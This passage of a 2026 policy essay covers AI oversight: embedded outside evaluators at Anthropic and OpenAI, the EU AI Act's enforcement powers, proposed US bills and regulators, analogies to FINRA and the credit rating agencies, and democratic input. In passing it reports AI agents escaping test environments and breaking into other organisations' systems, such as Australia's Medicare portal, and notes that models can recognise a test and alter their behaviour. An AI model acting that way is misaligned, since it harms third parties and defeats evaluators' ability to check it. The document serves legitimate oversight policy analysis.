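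The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of that kind. The firm also pointed to state laws that could make audits more than voluntary. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

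### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had already promised more ambitious oversight than the accord's auditor. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

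On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

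These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Only METR has this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report.

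Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, seems to conflict with that goal. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do honest work, but a harsh report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

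### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They are narrower than Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
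| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is embarrassing, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may not publish anything based only on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the findings. Readers might therefore learn that OpenAI would not confirm something without learning what it was.

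Critics thought this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work existed yet, and that it expected the relationships to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could, in many cases, approve each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

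A more basic gap is that nobody is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, as Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the four projects as useful research by credible groups, though Goodfire's looked to him like contract work for OpenAI, which had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Transluce may come closer to checking those promises in early 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

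METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the stronger of the two, but both are voluntary. Either company could end its programme after a damaging report, and the only immediate harm would be to its reputation.

### The European Union's powers

A developer that sells in Europe cannot dismiss the European Commission as its supervisor. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if the office suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. A scientific panel can also alert the office to a dangerous model.

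If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving false information. At Anthropic's revenue rate in May, its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Developers can respond before the Commission fines them, and can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

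The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a developer can release one and wait for objections. The Commission also cannot order a company to stop selling a model in the United States or training one in California. A company could respond to a restriction by leaving the EU market, which would hurt European customers as well.

Most developers use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, and normally use independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply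 with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the term isn't clearly defined, so they may have to negotiate access with each company.

Formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first big test. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open them, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked them how they contained and tested their models.

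Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On this reading, an agent that escaped during an internal evaluation was still part of exempt research. The exemption exists because regulating every experiment would make it harder to discover dangers before release.

The Commission has a good answer, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as deliberate trials, so an accidental escape would not count as one. The companies' argument is weakest for models already on sale at the time of the test.

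If the companies won, Europe's only body with the power to stop a model could act on what the model did to customers, but not on what it had done before its release to people who weren't customers. The 2026 incidents exposed this second kind of danger.

### Who could stop a release in the United States

No US agency has comparable powers. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market with a letter in June, but it relied on a disputed reading of export law and did not establish a procedure for future cases.

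OpenAI is a partial exception because of safety commitments it made when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained these in return for not opposing the change. The commitments let the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that they cover the kind of decisions OpenAI made before and after the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume training. The committee's members are not outsiders, but the two attorneys general, who are elected, can ask why they did not act.

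Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting officials "block or deter" the release of any model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis of the race but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public.

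Another proposal is to license the largest training runs. In May 2023, Altman proposed a similar scheme to the US Senate, in which a new agency would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Licensing training would let officials act before a dangerous model existed, and would cover models that a company uses only internally. But nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the agency would have to rely on a rough measure such as computing power. It might therefore delay a harmless large model and overlook a dangerous smaller one.

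### Three questions about who can say no

*Who Can Say No?*, a paper by four researchers based in Sweden and Britain, starts with disclosure instead of a new agency. It proposes that every developer publish its answers to three questions:

1. Which people in the organisation can stop a model, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
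3. What will the organisation do if AI starts building new AI too quickly for people to check?

A proper answer would name a person and a date, give a number that outsiders can measure, and identify a power to stop the company that someone has used or tested. OpenAI could give a fairly good answer to the first question, since its chief executive decides and it did pause work on Astra. Google's framework names no one, so citing it would not be a good answer. Anthropic's answer to the second question would be METR, which can only publish its disagreement.

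For the third question, the paper recommends publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap would be a warning but not proof of danger, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised activity by agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A company that trains a new model every few months could have started on the next one by then.

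The paper also distinguishes an evaluator from a supervisor. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank's goodwill for its pay. It can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or demand more capital. Under the proposal, a team inside each developer would be paid from a common fund and could stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a closed test environment. Developers would first agree to this by contract, and a law would follow.

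The contract is the weak part, as the paper largely admits. A company facing a stop that might cost it billions could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. The paper suggests that stops should take effect only once enough developers have signed, so that the first to agree does not fall behind. That is fair to the first signatory, but it gives every company a reason to wait. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea. The paper's questions take little effort to answer, however, and a refusal would be informative.

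A supervisor with strong powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest power.

### An industry regulator like the one for US brokers

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry regulator for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It oversees about 3,300 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers. The idea may appeal to Clayton, a former SEC chair, who has already cited finance as a field where regulators worked out risk models with the industry.

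FINRA's members fund it, but this gives them only limited influence. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join, so a firm that dislikes a decision cannot hire a more lenient regulator. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it. FINRA can demand records and can fine, suspend or expel a member. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.

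The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with the power to stop a release would probably need a public agency to oversee it, because American courts distrust private bodies that have final authority over their competitors.

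FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA had authority over his brokerage but not over his investment advice business, where the fraud took place. The SEC could have examined both, but it missed the fraud too. An AI regulator that supervised only releases would have a similar gap in its authority, because a model can do harm before it is released.

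Three features of FINRA would suit AI: compulsory membership, a majority of outsiders on the board, and a public agency that can overrule it. But FINRA has 3,300 firms to share its cost, so it does not depend much on any one of them. A body for frontier AI might have six members and lose much of its income and expertise if one stopped cooperating. FINRA also enforces many settled rules, such as those against trading a client's money without permission, whereas nobody has an equally settled rule for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Members of an AI body would therefore have far more room to shape the rules in their own favour.

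The United States also has no equivalent of the SEC for AI. CAISI can test models, but it can't approve an industry body's rules or overturn its decisions. Without an agency that has those powers, Hassabis's regulator would be a group of competitors, with Google among its most powerful members.

### What happened when issuers paid the rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show the risk of letting companies choose their own auditors. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that rating to 30 of these securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the ones it had rated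 triple-A that year.

Moody's earned $887 million from rating complex securities in 2006, 44% of its revenue. A bank that expected a poor rating could take its business to another agency, and former Moody's managers described pressure to keep market share. The banks' ability to choose their rating agency was a bigger problem than the fact that they paid for ratings, since FINRA's members also pay for their regulator.

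AI developers can currently make the same choice. A company that finds METR too critical could hire a consulting firm for its next audit and still meet its commitments under the accord. The temptation will grow if clean audits become commercially important, for example because insurers or government buyers require them. Banks wanted triple-A ratings for a similar reason, since many investors could buy only highly rated securities.

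The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company assign its auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit raters to complex securities, but the final law ordered only a study, and issuers still choose and pay their raters. A similar board for AI would be easier to create now, before auditors have large businesses to defend.

Assigning auditors would not have fixed everything, because even a perfectly independent agency would have made serious mistakes with Moody's tools. Moody's had no model designed for the risks of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 securities based on them. AI evaluators have a comparable problem, because AI models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Auditors should sometimes report that they cannot tell whether a model is safe, and a scheme that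 accepts only a pass or a fail will discourage them from saying so.

AI evaluators also have an advantage over credit rating agencies, because they have far fewer products to assess. Moody's rated tens of thousands of securities and could not study each one closely. Frontier developers release only a few important models a year, so an evaluator can spend months on each one if the company allows it.

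### Who could hear an appeal over access

Most of these checks are meant to catch a company that is too lax. An auditor who asks only whether a model is safe will not notice when a developer is too strict and wrongly turns away a security firm or hospital. By contrast, a firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal to a separate panel within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

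A developer could improve the process most quickly by having a second team review refused applications. That team could see the whole file, including evidence of fraud that the company does not want to reveal. It would correct simple errors, such as a failed identity check, but it would not help an applicant who suspected the company of protecting a favoured partner.

Courts are a poor substitute for a supervisor. Under US antitrust law a company can usually choose its customers, and the Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) against forcing firms to deal with their rivals. European competition law is somewhat more generous to excluded businesses, but it is slow. The European Commission took almost seven years to decide its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services. A security firm that wants Mythos needs an answer within weeks, because the advantage of early access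 may last only a few months.

An outside panel could work faster. EU law already lets users take a dispute to a certified independent body when a large platform removes their post or account. The platform has to engage with that body, though the ruling does not bind either side. A panel for AI access could check whether the developer had followed its published criteria, treated similar applicants alike, and explained its decision as fully as security allowed. The panel should leave it to people who have tested the model to judge how dangerous it is. If the developer had made a mistake, the panel could require different staff to make a new decision within two weeks, which would be safer than ordering immediate access.

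An industry body like Hassabis's could host such a panel, as long as no employee of a member company judged a case involving a rival. Developers would have to accept the panel's authority by contract, since Anthropic's terms currently leave access to its "sole discretion". The government could encourage them to do so by refusing to help a company choose its trusted partners unless rejected applicants could appeal.

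Refusals that come from the government need a different reviewer. Someone who objects to a Commerce Department licensing decision can generally appeal to an under secretary in the same department, who might be reviewing a decision the Commerce Secretary made personally. Congress has also limited ordinary court review of export controls. A judge with clearance to read the classified evidence would be more independent, and could also find out whether the developer or the government had actually made the decision.

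## Elected control, and people affected who have no vote

Auditors and judges can catch a reckless or unfair decision, but they are poorly placed to decide how much danger the public should accept or which uses of AI a government should give up. In a democracy, people generally expect elected representatives to decide these questions. In 2026, a handful of company executives and federal officials decided many of them in private, without political accountability, as Austin (2026) argued in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*.

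### Three tests of democratic oversight

It is easy to mistake oversight by officials for democratic oversight, because an elected president appoints the officials. But voters choose a president once every four years, on hundreds of issues at once, and President Trump cannot run again. Three questions give a better idea of whether a particular decision is under democratic control:

1. Did a legislature give this person or body the power to decide, and set limits on it?
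2. Could the people who will bear the consequences influence the decision, through a vote, a representative or a consultation that someone has to answer?
3. Can those people or their representatives reverse the decision without the consent of whoever made it?

OpenAI sets its own rule on when to tell the police about a violent user. The law allowed it to write the rule, but no legislature had asked it to or told it what to weigh, and the people of Tumbler Ridge had no say. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals after the killings there, and it could tighten them again at any time. Canada's parliament can overrule the company by passing a law on when AI companies must report a threat. The rule therefore does badly on the first two tests and passes the third, though legislating is slow.

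Unlike OpenAI's executives, the director of the National Security Agency answers to an elected president, and so has a better claim to speak for the public when the agency requests a pause in cryptography research. But no report identifies a law behind the request, and the banks and hospitals that rely on encryption could not comment on it because they had not heard of it. Congress could have ended or endorsed the pause only if members knew about it. A court would have had little to review, since the agency apparently issued no order. A private request from an official can therefore be harder to reverse than a company's published rule.

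The administration's approach to cooperation between the companies has a similar weakness. Austin describes how Trump first threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down, then signed an accord that lets them meet to set safety standards. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman revealed an investigation into several signatories. The companies can cooperate as long as the administration likes what they agree on, and Congress has not voted on any of it.

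The developers' own alternative is no more democratic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been designing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and define how companies report incidents. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that they plan to launch it by early 2027, and that Sam Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without the government. People harmed by AI would have no obvious way to influence what counts as an incident.

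### Weapons and surveillance in the defence bills

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so a law on the two uses that Anthropic refused would most likely be part of one. The act for fiscal year 2026 contained some "very limited guardrails", such as a requirement that intelligence agencies track how well AI performs, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

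The dispute with Anthropic prompted more ambitious proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, said it had made the need for guardrails on the department "even more clear", The Hill reported. Several other Democrats wrote their own bills, and on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the Republican majority's agreement, finished a draft that borrowed from those bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly with the provision that keeps authority over lethal force with humans.

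The committee's draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but allow it to help choose targets for one. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Most of the elected representatives on the committee preferred permission with conditions to the ban that Anthropic had chosen.

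Even so, the draft would make a difference. The requirement for human judgment over the use of force now rests only on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Emil Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", and he expected it to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. If the requirement were in a statute, only Congress could remove it. That would also give the human-control clause in OpenAI's contract a firmer legal basis.

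The draft is weaker on domestic surveillance, where it is less specific than the rival Democratic bills. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its version on 22 July, with a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the department. The Senate has not debated its version because Democrats blocked it on 14 July over military action against Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The act's future was still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The limits on autonomous weapons could easily fail because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

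### Bills on frontier models

The first detailed federal proposal of 2026 was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June from a Republican and a Democrat in the House (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would let each large developer choose its own danger thresholds, but government-licensed auditors would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The draft defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

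With that definition, Congress would at least have voted on how much risk is acceptable. But the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. An auditor could approve a model that makes millions of office workers a little faster and slightly raises the chance of a pandemic, and the definition gives no extra weight to people who would never use the model.

The draft counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. So it would probably have required OpenAI to report its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which California's law did not require. But the draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so it would do little about a dangerous military use.

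For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. Trahan's office said this would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter of opposition (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

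The sponsors then split the draft. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the new bill "a visibility bill at heart" because it relied mainly on reports and audits, though it also included an emergency power. In November Trahan rewrote the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

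*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two stronger proposals that had appeared by early December. One, Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim thinks this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the main gain would be a legal basis that companies and courts could examine.

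The SAFE AI Act goes further by placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before even the companies' own staff used them. The commerce secretary could block a release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's models improve. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, describe their proposal as a minimum that states could build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, by which time developers may have released several more generations of models.

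The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

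Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide whether companies may build the most powerful systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that surpasses people, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the list of traits would criminalise AI that people already use.

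The companies have written proposals too. OpenAI published a blueprint called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic privately sent members of Congress a draft bill. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale.

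Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to shut down a company's products by sending a letter on a Friday evening. That would protect every developer from arbitrary orders, but it would also make some justified orders against Anthropic harder to issue.

| Proposal | Decision it would take from companies | Who would decide | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | What human control a weapon needs | Congress | Through committee, stalled in the Senate |
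| FRONTIER Act, revised | Whether a dangerous model can stay in use | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Rewritten by its Democratic sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, releases and the pace of development | The Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Every release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | New Senate bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Whether to shut down in an emergency | The Department of Homeland Security | In committee |
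| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whether to build superintelligent AI | Congress | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Whether to halt a model in an emergency | A federal judge | Private draft |

The table omits the Great American AI Act draft because it would leave decisions with companies and mostly require them to explain and defend those decisions. The other proposals deal mainly with whether a developer may build, release or keep running a model, and much less with who gets a restricted model first. Companies and officials would therefore probably go on deciding which banks and hospitals have to wait.

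Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed giving affected people a formal role inside AI companies. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and its board would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is not yet a bill. One risk is that a Congress that votes on individual companies could punish one for its politics.

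### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so if every Democrat agreed, they would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

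The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 Senate votes are within reach but a veto-proof majority for a strong law is not. He expects more from popular measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents, and from attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

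The new majority can investigate without the president's signature. A committee could subpoena the White House's unpublished framework, or officials' messages to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. The administration might resist in court. But Congress cannot reverse a request officials made privately until it knows what they asked for, so hearings may do more for democratic control in 2027 than any of the bills.

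Democrats still have to agree on who runs these investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

States may act sooner, though the White House has intervened there too. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. AI may have had little to do with that result, but opposing the White House on it did not prevent him from winning.

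### What Americans told pollsters

Polls in 2026 found majorities in favour of more AI regulation. According to Austin, 57% of Americans in a Wall Street Journal poll favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

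The Quinnipiac question is more informative than most because it mentions a downside, slower development, but few people expect to feel that. Support might well be lower if a question mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese lead in AI. The word "independent" also leaves open who would write the standards, so someone who wants Congress to do it and someone who wants an industry body with outside directors could both have said yes.

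Voters' priorities are harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but that figure combines worries about dangerous models with worries about electricity bills. Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democratic victory. The polls are good reason for Congress to act, but they provide very little guidance on whether a developer or a defence department should decide what a military model may do.

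### Companies that asked the public

Developers have occasionally asked the public to help write their rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" and trained one small model on it and another on the constitution its staff had written. The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's version was about as capable as the other and showed less social bias.

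The experiment led Anthropic to add a principle on respecting disability rights to Claude's actual constitution in 2024, based on participants' proposals. Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and participants could not require it to adopt the others.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of consulting the public. The teams found that people's views often changed and that those with poor internet access were hard to reach. The grants did not commit OpenAI to any result. In 2025 the company compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages to match those views and declined to change others.

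Microsoft AI used a more familiar method in 2026, when it opened a draft code of conduct for comment. Anyone can respond to an open consultation, so it can turn up problems that a small sample would miss, but the people who respond tend to have strong views or a financial interest. A US agency that consults this way on a binding rule normally has to answer the important objections, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't, but a company faces no such penalty for ignoring comments.

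Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects dealt mainly with how a chatbot should answer people. A company could use the same methods to ask participants how long a hospital should wait for a restricted model, or how large a risk of catastrophe is tolerable. Participants would need time with experts and could not see classified tests, but they could still judge how much risk they would accept. Under the three tests, though, the result would still be advice unless the company bound itself to follow it.

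### Countries that depend on American models

Most people who use American models cannot vote for Congress, so a law it passed would not give them a say. Görgen, who writes about the Global South, complained that the rest of the world was absent when the White House and six companies reached their accord in September, only days after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach.

Dependence on American AI also gives Washington leverage. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral AI, asked of a country that America had cut off, "Are your factories going to still run?" Mensch has a commercial interest in the warning, since his company sells an alternative, but the June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that the danger is real. In July The Economist set out what dependent countries could do, and dismissed the idea of a state-funded rival. Such a rival would have to compete with OpenAI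 and Anthropic, which had each raised well over $100 billion. An earlier attempt to challenge an American company, the search engine Quaero, which France and Germany announced in 2005 to compete with Google, is now largely forgotten.

A more realistic option is for countries to build data centres at home. This keeps sensitive data in the country and protects the country from losing computing power overnight. The main obstacles are permits and electricity. Connecting a data centre to the grid takes about three years in Britain and India, compared with two in America, and a nine-month delay can hurt a project nearly as much as doubling its electricity bill. A local data centre also does not give a country control of the model. If Claude ran in a data centre near Lagos, Anthropic or the US government could still withdraw it unless Nigeria held a copy of the weights.

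An open-weight model solves that problem if the country can accept a lag of some months and supply its own safeguards. But several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a government that adopts one to reduce its dependence on the United States may end up relying on China for the next version.

A country could instead bargain for access. It might offer a developer land and power for data centres in return for the same models that Americans get, or become such a large customer that the developer lobbies against export controls. The developer could keep its side of the first bargain only if the US government allowed it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the administration's unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Lobbying by a developer would help Japan far more than Malawi, because Japan can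 buy far more from it.

A few countries have leverage because they supply something American developers need, but most do not. Taiwan makes advanced chips, South Korea makes memory, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers depend on. Withholding these goods would hurt the countries' own exporters and might bring retaliation, so the leverage is mostly useful for deterring a cut-off of their AI access.

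None of these options gives foreigners a say in how an American developer sets its danger thresholds. Their own governments can regulate what companies sell to them, as the EU does, if their markets are large enough that the companies won't leave. Congress could also give foreigners some protection. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, an agency like Services Australia might be able to sue in an American court.

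### Private refusal as a check on the state

Moving decisions from companies to elected governments also has dangers. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army detailed counts of where Japanese Americans lived, which helped it remove about 120,000 people from the West Coast. An elected president ordered the removal, and Congress backed it with criminal penalties. Many of the older people affected had no vote because the law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens. A government with a capable AI model and purchased location data could now find members of a minority much faster, and might do so with the approval of most voters.

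Some writers therefore value a company's ability to refuse government demands. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that large technology companies can restrain government surveillance because agencies need their help to carry it out. In 2016, for example, Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, challenged a court order to do so, and argued its case in public. The FBI eventually got into the phone another way, but by then courts and Congress were discussing what the government should be able to demand.

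On this view, Anthropic's two restrictions protected people whom the law had neglected. The company gave its reasons publicly and risked a lot of revenue, which makes it harder to dismiss the refusal as a bid for power. A mistaken refusal to help with surveillance is also easier to correct than mistaken surveillance, because the government loses time but can look for another supplier, whereas people it has wrongly tracked or detained may never recover.

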